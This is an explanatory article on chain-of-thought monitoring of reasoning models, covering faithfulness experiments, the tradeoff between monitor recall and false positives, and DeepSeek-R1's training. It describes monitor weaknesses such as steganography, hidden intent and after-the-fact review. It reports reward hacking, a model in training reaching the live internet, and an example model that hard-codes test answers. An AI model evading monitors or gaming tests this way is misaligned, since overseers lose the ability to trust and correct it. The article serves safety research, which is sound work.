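# Chain-of-thought monitoring as a safety opportunity created by reasoning models

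## Chains of thought, reasoning models and monitors

A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before it answers or acts. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful results), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of supervising AI systems by reading their chains of thought. A CoT monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test or to use a password without permission.

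AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group METR. Developers wanted models to reason in writing because it made them better at hard problems, and the chance to monitor these chains of thought was a by-product. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), OpenAI researcher Korbak attributes this to luck. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

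### Why a language model needs to write things down

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). The model takes in all the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a step called sampling, software picks one token according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more runs. Because sampling is partly random, the same question can lead to different answers.

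In a single run, the numbers that represent the text pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers at each position in the text with information from earlier positions, then transforms the result. Engineers fix the number of layers, known as the depth, when they design the model. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel. It can do much less serial work, where each step needs the result of the previous one, because each layer can build only on the layers below it and the number of layers is limited.

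Suppose a model is given the order of five cups and a long list of rearrangements, and must state the final order immediately. It can combine some of the rearrangements in parallel, but with any fixed number of layers, it will fail if the list is long enough. The problem becomes easy if the model can write a line giving the new order after each rearrangement, because each line is only one small step from the last.

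Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it must answer immediately, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. The five-cups problem is outside this class. If the model first writes T intermediate steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute, provided the size of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model still can't solve problems outside AC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion,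 finding that a logarithmic chain adds little power but a chain proportional to the input length makes transformers substantially more capable on sequential problems.

Theorems like these establish what some transformer could compute, but not whether training would find it. So Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) suits parallel computation, and very shallow models could do it. On the other three tasks (combining permutations, repeated squaring and computing a logic circuit's output), models without a chain of thought either needed great depth or failed, while models with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

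Inside the model, results travel up through the layers and across to later positions, never back down. A conclusion from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom only as a token, which the model writes in one run and reads in the next. As a made-up example, a model with 100 layers that answers at once can carry out a chain of about 100 dependent operations. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can carry out about 100,000. The text therefore serves as working memory, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival laboratories, bases much of its case for monitoring on that fact. *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) compares the text to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself.

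*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found some direct evidence that the tokens in a chain of thought store intermediate values, much as variables do in a program, though only in one small model and on two artificial tasks.

This argument does not require the notes to be in English, and their readability is a property of the models that companies happen to have built so far. A model could in principle use tokens as a private code. Today's models mostly write readable prose because they were first trained on enormous amounts of human text. A model could also be designed to reason without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes models that gain extra sequential steps by passing their internal numbers through the same layers again, without writing a token in between. In theory, these looped models can carry out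 any deterministic computation that a chain of thought allows, in the same number of iterations.

### What a monitor can learn from the text

A model may reason in text out of necessity, because it cannot do the task otherwise, or out of propensity, because it merely tends to. Most people need paper to multiply 4,738 by 6,915, and this necessity means that anyone who looks at the paper will see the partial products. A shopper who mutters "milk, eggs, bread" does so out of propensity and could shop just as well in silence, in which case a bystander would not learn what is on the list.

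Monitoring is more dependable when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, such as planning a long intrusion, than when it does so out of habit, which a change in training could remove. But Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task, the written reasoning might contain only the part that looks innocent. They also leave open whether the worst harms require much reasoning. An agent with broad access to a company's systems, for example, can delete a database with one short command.

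*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that monitors failed even when the models needed the chain of thought to reach the answer. The useful information must have been somewhere in the text, but the monitor did not pick it up. Rationalisation, the usual explanation for such failures, cannot account for these cases because it assumes the model had already worked out its answer internally and produced the text afterwards.

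Monitorability describes how well monitoring works in a given case. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines it as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In CoT monitoring, the main evidence is the chain of thought. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it.

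A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the causes of the model's answer, which is a stricter requirement than monitoring needs. If a model adds 47 and 38 by some internal shortcut and then writes out the schoolbook method of carrying the one, the written account is unfaithful, but this doesn't hinder a monitor looking for sabotage. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore requires only that the model cannot reason about dangerous things without the monitor catching it, which is narrower than complete faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also treats faithfulness separately, and measures whether a person can follow the text (legibility) and whether the text contains all the reasoning that the model needed (coverage).

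*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns against assuming that a readable chain of thought is complete, because the model learned to produce it and its contents depend on the pressures that shaped it in training.

### From a flag to a decision

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that a monitor may read an agent's actions (the commands it runs, the tools it calls, the answers it gives), its chain of thought, or both. The monitor typically outputs a score for how suspicious the run looks, or a verdict with a short reason. A score above some threshold counts as a flag. The developer's system can then block the action, discard it and sample another from the same model, or pass the case to a person.

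A monitor can block an action only if it finishes before the action takes effect, and much monitoring has happened afterward. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic, with review coming about 30 minutes after the fact. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week.

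By late October OpenAI had described a layered monitoring system, outlined in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For some traffic, classifiers that need little compute first screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent pieces together the sequence of events. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a case from September in which a model in training found a way onto the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

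Two numbers describe how well a monitor separates bad runs from harmless ones. Recall is the share of bad runs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. In an invented example, agents complete 10,000 runs, 50 of them bad, and the monitor has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
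|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All runs | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Only about one flag in six is correct, because the 2 percent false-positive rate applies to 9,950 harmless runs and produces 199 false alarms, compared with 40 correct ones. Suppose the developer raises the threshold, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.2 percent and recall to 60 percent. There would be far fewer flags to review, about 20 false and 30 correct, but the monitor would miss 20 bad runs instead of 10.

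The better setting depends on how much work each flag creates. If a person must read every flag and can read thirty a week, 239 flags take eight weeks. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite the warning example of cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 percent of security operations centre staff report burnout.

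Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with a high false-positive rate can still be useful when resampling takes little compute. If a flag only triggers another sample, the 199 false alarms use some computing time, but nobody has to review them. Retries still need a limit, and a person should review the case after a few flags in a row. If a model misbehaves on every attempt and the monitor independently catches each attempt with 80 percent probability, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about two in three.

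In real use, nobody would know that the monitor had missed ten bad runs. OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the activity that its first screen lets through for further review, partly to find out what the screen misses. In the invented example, a 5 percent sample of the unflagged runs would be 488 runs, with an average of 0.5 bad runs among them. A check of that size would expose a monitor that had missed hundreds of bad runs, but it would quite likely find none of the ten. Also, a recall figure measured on models that misbehave openly does not necessarily apply to models that try to avoid detection.

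### What "slower" could mean

CoT monitoring came out of a capability advance, so it might have arrived later if capabilities had advanced more slowly. People who want slower AI progress therefore face the uncomfortable question of whether that delay would have been a loss. The answer depends partly on whether the dangers that monitoring is meant to catch would also have arrived later. A two-year delay in monitoring would have done no harm if the dangers were delayed by two years as well, but it might have done a great deal if they were not.

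It also depends on what people mean by "slower", which proposals often leave vague. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November 2026 for measures to manage the pace of frontier development. That phrase could cover at least three policies.

One possibility is that developers scale all training more slowly, increasing computing power, data and spending at a lower rate. Reasoning models would then arrive later, along with other AI advances, but it is unclear whether events would happen in the same order.

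Another is a pause at a fixed capability level, in which developers stop building stronger models but keep studying and using the ones they have. Its effect on monitoring depends heavily on when it happens. A pause in early 2023 would have left researchers with models that reasoned in writing mainly when a user prompted them to, whereas a pause in 2025 would have left them with reasoning models whose text a monitor could often use. OpenAI has since made a partial and temporary pause, stopping internal training and holding back its model GPT‑6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

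The remaining policy is to delay one technique while everything else goes ahead, which can help or hurt monitoring depending on the technique. Delaying designs that let a model reason at length without writing would keep the readable text that monitors now use useful for longer, but that text would have arrived later if reinforcement learning on long reasoning had been held back.

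## Prompted reasoning before 2024 and what safety researchers did with it

Language models could be prompted to write out their reasoning before reasoning models existed. According to *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), anonymous posters on the message board 4chan noticed in late 2020 that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, could solve maths problems it had just failed if they asked it to show its work first. They changed only the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Reynolds and McDonell wrote about this kind of "prompt programming" in 2021. That year, Nye and colleagues had models write down a Python program's intermediate results line by line, on what they called a scratchpad, before predicting its output.

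### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, gave the technique its name. At the time, people often showed a model a few sample questions with their answers before asking a new one. Wei and colleagues added the steps in between. In a sample problem about tennis balls, for instance, they first counted the balls in the new cans, then added them to the old ones. The model followed the pattern and wrote out steps for the new question too. Eight such examples were enough for most of the maths tests, without retraining any model.

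In one toy task from "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, when it answered immediately. With worked examples it scored between 71.4 and 99.6 percent, depending on who had written the examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. On problems that took a single step, scores rose only slightly or fell.

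Useful written reasoning also depended on scale from the beginning. Wei and colleagues saw gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Most models with fewer than 10 billion did worse with a chain of thought, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

Two control experiments tested whether the content of the steps mattered. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no written reasoning to draw on. In the other, it gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. Both versions scored about the same as prompting without a chain of thought, so the model seemed to be using what it had written.

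Wei and colleagues also read some of the chains by hand. Of 50 in which LaMDA had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, 48 were logically and mathematically correct, and the other two reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 46 percent were correct apart from a small error, such as a calculator error, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings or incoherent steps. A person could often see where the model had gone wrong. The paper called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour but acknowledged that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question. However, these were school maths problems, in which a reader can check every line and nothing gives the model an incentive to conceal its reasoning.

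Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could replace the worked examples. Anyone could then get a chain of thought from a large model by adding a few words to the prompt.

### Externalized reasoning oversight

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety, published a post called *Externalized reasoning oversight*. She proposed making a language model reason out loud and checking that reasoning for anything people would not approve of, such as planning to deceive someone or seeking power as a means to another goal. Checking only the final output would miss a model that gave acceptable answers for bad reasons.

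The plan had three conditions. First, researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, meaning that it was responsible for the answer and that the model could not do disapproved reasoning elsewhere unnoticed. Second, they would need models that passed those tests. Lanham suggested building models with fewer layers, which could do less serial work internally and would have to rely more on the text. Another suggestion was to train a model against an adversary that tried to read the answer from its internal states while it was still reasoning. Third, automated tools, essentially CoT monitors, would have to scan the reasoning before the system acted on it and, if they found something bad, block the action and raise an alarm.

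The post also described using the scanner to train the model by rewarding reasoning that people approved of. Lanham warned that the model might learn to disguise its reasoning instead of changing it, possibly by hiding messages in innocent-looking text (steganography). A commenter pointed out that a model's reasoning may drift away from ordinary language even if nobody scores it, because a model rewarded for correct conclusions gains by packing more meaning into each token than a human writer would. That worry applies to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result.

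Other commenters doubted that the approach would catch the worst dangers. One guessed that when humans drove species to extinction, they had almost always done it by changing the species' environment, without setting out to kill it. An AI with a large project might likewise do enormous harm without thinking about people at all, and a monitor would have to work out the consequences of the plan for itself. Lanham replied that the proposal was aimed at disapproved reasoning and that other failures would need other remedies. This limits the method, but a monitor would still be useful against deception and sabotage, which usually involve some thought about the people being deceived.

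The proposal included no experimental evidence, and Lanham described the draft tests of authenticity as qualitative and far from foolproof. It was also unclear whether models built to depend on their written reasoning could compete with ordinary ones.

*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* gave a reason to expect dangerous plans to appear in the text. It argued that deceiving people takes more serial steps than a transformer can do in a single forward pass, so a model will have to plan its deceptions in writing as long as writing remains the most efficient way to get more steps. The argument depends on all of these assumptions, and the post warned that AIs of this kind "are not safe by default". It recommended work on defeating steganography and on highly reliable ways of supervising text.

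### Explanations that left out the cause

By 2023 researchers had begun to test whether a model's written reasoning was responsible for its answer. Turpin and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt that nudged the model towards a particular answer, for instance by making (A) the correct option in every example. In some cases the model gave the answer that the examples favoured, but its chain of thought justified that answer on other grounds and never mentioned the pattern.

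Someone who read only the chain of thought would have mistaken a biased answer for a considered one. The result also fits the distinction between necessity and propensity: picking up a pattern in a few examples takes no long calculation, so the model does not need to write it out. But Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that Turpin and colleagues had constructed their prompts adversarially. The Turpin experiment showed that a chain of thought could omit the real cause of an answer, but not how often this happened in ordinary use.

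### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked at ordinary questions instead. They mainly tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question and then altered them. If the model had already settled on an answer and was only justifying it, damaging the justification should not change the answer.

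In the first test, the researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. In the second, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2 percent. It was plainly using the text in this case, because after the inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, it calculated 6 percent, found no such option, and picked 4.67 percent.

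The table covers five of the eight tasks. The last two columns show roughly how often, on average, each kind of interference changed the answer, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
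| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra, the model's answer with a full chain of thought differed from its answer without one more than 60 percent of the time. On the three easiest tasks, the answers differed less than 10 percent of the time. The model could answer 96 percent of the easy science questions without writing anything, so its explanations there were mostly unnecessary. On the logic questions, writing barely improved accuracy, yet the answers still depended on what the model wrote, so a model's reliance on its written reasoning does not simply follow from how much that reasoning helps.

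Lanham and colleagues ran two more tests for hidden computation or coded messages in the reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise above what the model achieved without reasoning. Then they had another model reword the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried a code, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. For models of that generation, these results were fairly good evidence that neither hidden computation nor steganography explained the benefit of chains of thought.

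The effect of model size was less encouraging. When the researchers compared answers with and without a chain of thought, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks. Models smaller than 13 billion gained little or nothing from a chain of thought, so reliance on it often peaked at a middle size, in models that were able to use the text and still needed it. On addition problems, whose difficulty the researchers could control, larger models also relied less on their written working, and all models relied on it less when the sums were easier. Wei and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in their coin task, which PaLM could do without writing out its reasoning but the much smaller LaMDA could not.

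The set of tasks that a model must reason about in writing changes as models get stronger. A stronger model no longer needs to write out its reasoning on problems that were hard for weaker models, but it does need to on problems that weaker models could not solve at all. Whether this helps or hurts monitoring depends on which group includes the dangerous actions.

These tests measured how much a model's answer relied on its chain of thought, which is only part of faithfulness. A model can describe its reasons accurately even if it would have reached the same answer without writing them out, and a chain that influences the answer can still leave out something important. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to see the model's internal reasoning and compare it with the text. Researchers have kept using the method despite these limits. *Mechanistic Evidence for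 Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, corrupts individual steps and cuts off everything after them. Faithfulness tests on reasoning models came later.

A companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), tried to make models depend more on what they write. It had models split a question into smaller questions and answer those separately. The models then needed much more of the written reasoning to reach their final answer, and they changed the answer more often when the researchers corrupted the reasoning. Developers could therefore increase a model's reliance on its written reasoning by splitting up the work in this way.

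### Why prompted reasoning was a weak safety signal

Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape how the assistant models of 2023 replied. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the assistant for replies that the second model scores highly. When an assistant reasoned step by step, the reasoning was part of the reply, so training pushed it to look helpful and harmless too. Safety researchers call this optimisation pressure on the chain of thought (CoT), a term that covers any training signal that directly or indirectly rewards the reasoning for how it looks.

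Lanham and colleagues raised the possibility that RLHF would teach models to disguise reasoning that raters disliked. If an assistant tends to flatter its users, for example, raters will mark down a reply that says "the user wants to hear yes, so the answer is yes" and prefer one that finds respectable arguments for yes. Training may then teach the assistant to keep flattering users without saying so. The paper's rewording test would have detected a code hidden in the phrasing, but not a thought that the model left out. Lanham and colleagues also noted that models without RLHF might rely more on their own text, but they did not test this.

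The other weakness was that models could do so much without writing out any reasoning. Sprague and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2024 and found that models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from a chain of thought outside maths, logic and coding. Telling a user a convenient lie, or agreeing to a request that the model should refuse, falls outside those areas. Even when models did write out their reasoning, they wrote little. The chains that Lanham and colleagues collected averaged four sentences.

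Agents were a more promising subject, because they wrote down thoughts as they worked. In November 2023 Naihin and colleagues published *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, which may describe the first working example of CoT monitoring. Their monitor read both the thoughts and the actions of AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. Access to the thoughts helped the monitor catch unsafe behaviour, including unsafe code. Researchers did not adopt the idea immediately. A month later, Greenblatt and colleagues published an influential study of how to supervise models that might be untrustworthy, and it did not include CoT monitoring.

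### What existed by August 2024

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A month earlier, the main steps towards CoT monitoring were these:

- Late 2020: users knew that GPT-3 did better at maths if it showed its work.
- January 2022: Google researchers had tested chain-of-thought prompting on several families of models and found that it needed scale.
- 3 August 2022: Lanham had proposed automated oversight of written reasoning and warned against training on the overseer's verdicts.
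- 2023: Turpin and colleagues had shown that an explanation could omit the cause of an answer.
- July 2023: Anthropic researchers had measured how far answers depended on the text, and found that the dependence varied by task and usually fell in the largest models.
- November 2023: Naihin and colleagues had tested a monitor that read an agent's thoughts.
- August 2024: the public still had no model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so nobody outside the laboratories could test a monitor on one.

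## How reinforcement learning produced readable reasoning in o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that did not reason at length, solved 9 percent. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning on the chain of thought for the improvement but described the training only in outline.

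In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model with scores similar to o1's. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains the training method much more fully than OpenAI's announcement explained o1's. DeepSeek trained two models: DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, which went through several more stages. Some of those stages changed how its reasoning reads. OpenAI's announcement does not give enough detail to tell whether o1 learned in the same way.

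### One step of training

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text but had no training yet as an assistant. Each step of R1-Zero's training went as follows:

1. The software picked 32 questions whose answers a program could check, such as maths problems with a definite result or coding problems with test cases.
2. The model wrote 16 different outputs for each question, each a chain of thought followed by an answer.
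3. A program scored the answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. An algorithm adjusted the model's parameters slightly. Every token in the more successful outputs, including the reasoning, became more likely, and every token in the less successful ones became less likely.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which comes to about 5.3 million outputs.

This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, with the small exception that the model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between two fixed markers. The program therefore checked that a chain of thought was present, but not what it contained.

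To decide which outputs had done well, DeepSeek compared each one with the others for the same question. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives every output a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four outputs for a question and two of them are right. The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

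| Output | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| B | Right | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| C | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training then makes the text of A and B more likely and the text of C and D less likely. If only A were right, its advantage would be about +1.7 and the others' about −0.6 each, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four were wrong, none would score better than the others, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

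The advantage applies to a whole output, so a pointless remark in output A gets the same +1 as the step that solved the problem. Over millions of outputs, such remarks should appear about as often in wrong outputs as in right ones, so their gains and losses should roughly cancel. Steps that help will appear more often in right outputs, so they will become more common.

### What the model learned to write

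R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its outputs also grew much longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length. Guo and colleagues found that words associated with checking and correcting, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 steps. In one chain of thought, the model stopped halfway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its working.

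DeepSeek had given R1-Zero no worked examples of catching its own errors. Outputs in which the model caught its errors presumably ended in right answers more often, and training made such outputs more likely.

The finished R1 solved 61.8 percent of the problems in a set of 2024 maths competitions, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent and wrote an average of 711 tokens. R1's reasoning gave monitors much more to read than the chains of about four sentences that Anthropic studied in 2023.

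Sampling more short answers did not match the gains from a long chain of thought. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts by GPT-4o, the model's AIME score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. In a long chain of thought, a model can use or correct its earlier lines, which it cannot do across separate attempts.

DeepSeek had also tried scoring the intermediate steps with a second model, called a process reward model. It abandoned this approach because steps were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and because the model in training learned to exploit the scorer's flaws, known as reward hacking. These objections were practical and unrelated to keeping the reasoning honest. If process rewards had worked better, DeepSeek might well have trained its model to write reasoning that scored well.

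### A working variable

Unlike the explanations that assistant models gave in 2023, a reasoning model's chain of thought comes before the reply, and outcome-based training does not reward how it looks. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the model's activations, the internal numbers passed between layers, because this training shapes both only through their contribution to the final answer.

Suppose a model has to write a function that passes ten tests. It writes in its chain of thought, "I can't find a general solution, so I'll just return the expected value for each of these ten inputs." The code passes and receives a reward of 1. That sentence would probably lower the reward if it appeared in an explanation to the user, so training would discourage it there. In the chain of thought it isn't penalized, and it helps the model write the code that follows. A monitor can therefore read an admission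 that the model would have learned to leave out of its reply.

But training in the same example also rewarded cheating, because a program that checks only results gives the same reward to a real solution and a fake one that passes. OpenAI reported instances of reward hacking in its tests of o1. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can therefore encourage misbehaviour as well as leave readable evidence of it, which complicates any claim that reasoning models were simply good luck for safety.

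Although the training does not penalise the model for writing down its plan, it also does not encourage the model to write the plan down if it can produce the fake solution without doing so.

DeepSeek's safety tests give some evidence that reasoning contains things the final answer leaves out. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 without an external filter scored 58 percent for safety when the evaluation covered only its answers, but 35 percent when it also covered the chain of thought. This evidence is limited. R1 did especially badly on requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. On five other sets of safety tests, including the reasoning changed the score by only about a point or less, and sometimes raised it. The tests also checked for forbidden content, which is easier to define than a hidden intention.

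### Why the reasoning stayed readable

R1-Zero's training reward would not have penalised the model for reasoning in a private code. Its reasoning stayed mostly readable because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned from human text. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mainly from web pages and e-books in English and Chinese. These included a lot of maths and code, and therefore many examples of people working through problems.

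Reinforcement learning of this kind builds on what the model already writes. At first, nearly all of that is ordinary language, so the chains that lead to right answers are too, and training makes the model write more chains like them. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency a "natural language prior".

The tendency would be especially strong if reinforcement learning mostly selected among the base model's existing ways of reasoning. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI agents' reasoning auditable, cites Yue and colleagues for this view but calls it contested. On this view, the base model behind R1-Zero occasionally checked its work because its training text included people checking theirs, and reinforcement learning made this behavior common.

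None of this guarantees that the text will stay readable. The formula would favour any peculiar notation that led to right answers slightly more often. A commenter on Lanham's 2022 post had warned about this kind of drift. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

DeepSeek's algorithm penalized R1-Zero for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, but the penalty had a small weight, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps. R1-Zero therefore had to stay fairly close to recent versions of itself, but over 10,400 steps it could still move a long way from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and that model's language habits.

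DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning did drift somewhat from readable language. Guo and colleagues describe it as poorly readable and report that it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, probably because the base model had trained mostly on those two languages. The drift was mild, since a monitor that knows both languages can still follow such a chain. But it appeared in the first model of this kind whose training was described publicly in detail, and DeepSeek had to intervene to stop it.

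### How DeepSeek edited R1's reasoning

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward directly to the reward for the answer. This reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language, so a 200-word chain with 30 words in the wrong language would get 0.85.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the reward by training a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The model increasingly mixed languages as training went on without the reward, but the share of words in the target language stayed stable when the reward was used. Maths performance was about the same, and coding performance was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this reduction because people preferred the more readable text. It did not report the same comparison for the full-sized model, so the effect on performance at that scale is unknown.

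The language-consistency reward puts optimisation pressure on the CoT, but this is fairly harmless for monitoring because a model can still write down a plan to cheat in consistent English. The reward is also a weak protection for readability, since a chain containing only English words can use them in senses that no English speaker would recognise.

R1's other training stages affected its reasoning in more ways, as the table shows. The intermediate versions are called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

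| Model | Training | Direct influence on the chain of thought | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | Markers around the reasoning | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of edited chains | Conversational style, one language | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | Language-consistency reward | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Examples filtered for readability | 78.1% |
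| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | Language-consistency and harmlessness rewards | 79.8% |

To make the edited chains for Dev1, DeepSeek took correct, readable outputs from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this to make the product more pleasant to use. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I", and phrases like "Hmm, let me break this down" come partly from this choice of style. Guo and colleagues warn that the style may lead users to trust the model too much, and say that its vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

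The first round of editing coincided with a large fall in maths performance, which DeepSeek attributed to the small size of the dataset. Later stages more than recovered the loss, so readable reasoning did not prevent R1 from matching o1.

The harmlessness reward matters more for monitoring. In the last 400 steps of training, DeepSeek used two additional models to score replies to general questions. The helpfulness model read only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model read the whole reply, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek thus deliberately trained R1's reasoning to look harmless. Lanham had warned in 2022 that such training might teach a model to disguise its reasoning, and OpenAI's *Chain of thought monitoring* later reported that strong supervision of this kind can teach models to hide their intent while they continue to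 misbehave.

There is no sign that this happened to R1. Four hundred steps is a short period, and the HarmBench scores suggest that plenty of unsafe material remained in the reasoning. Still, R1-Zero is the better example of reasoning that developers left alone, and findings about R1's chains of thought may not apply to models trained only on outcomes.

### What OpenAI decided at the launch of o1

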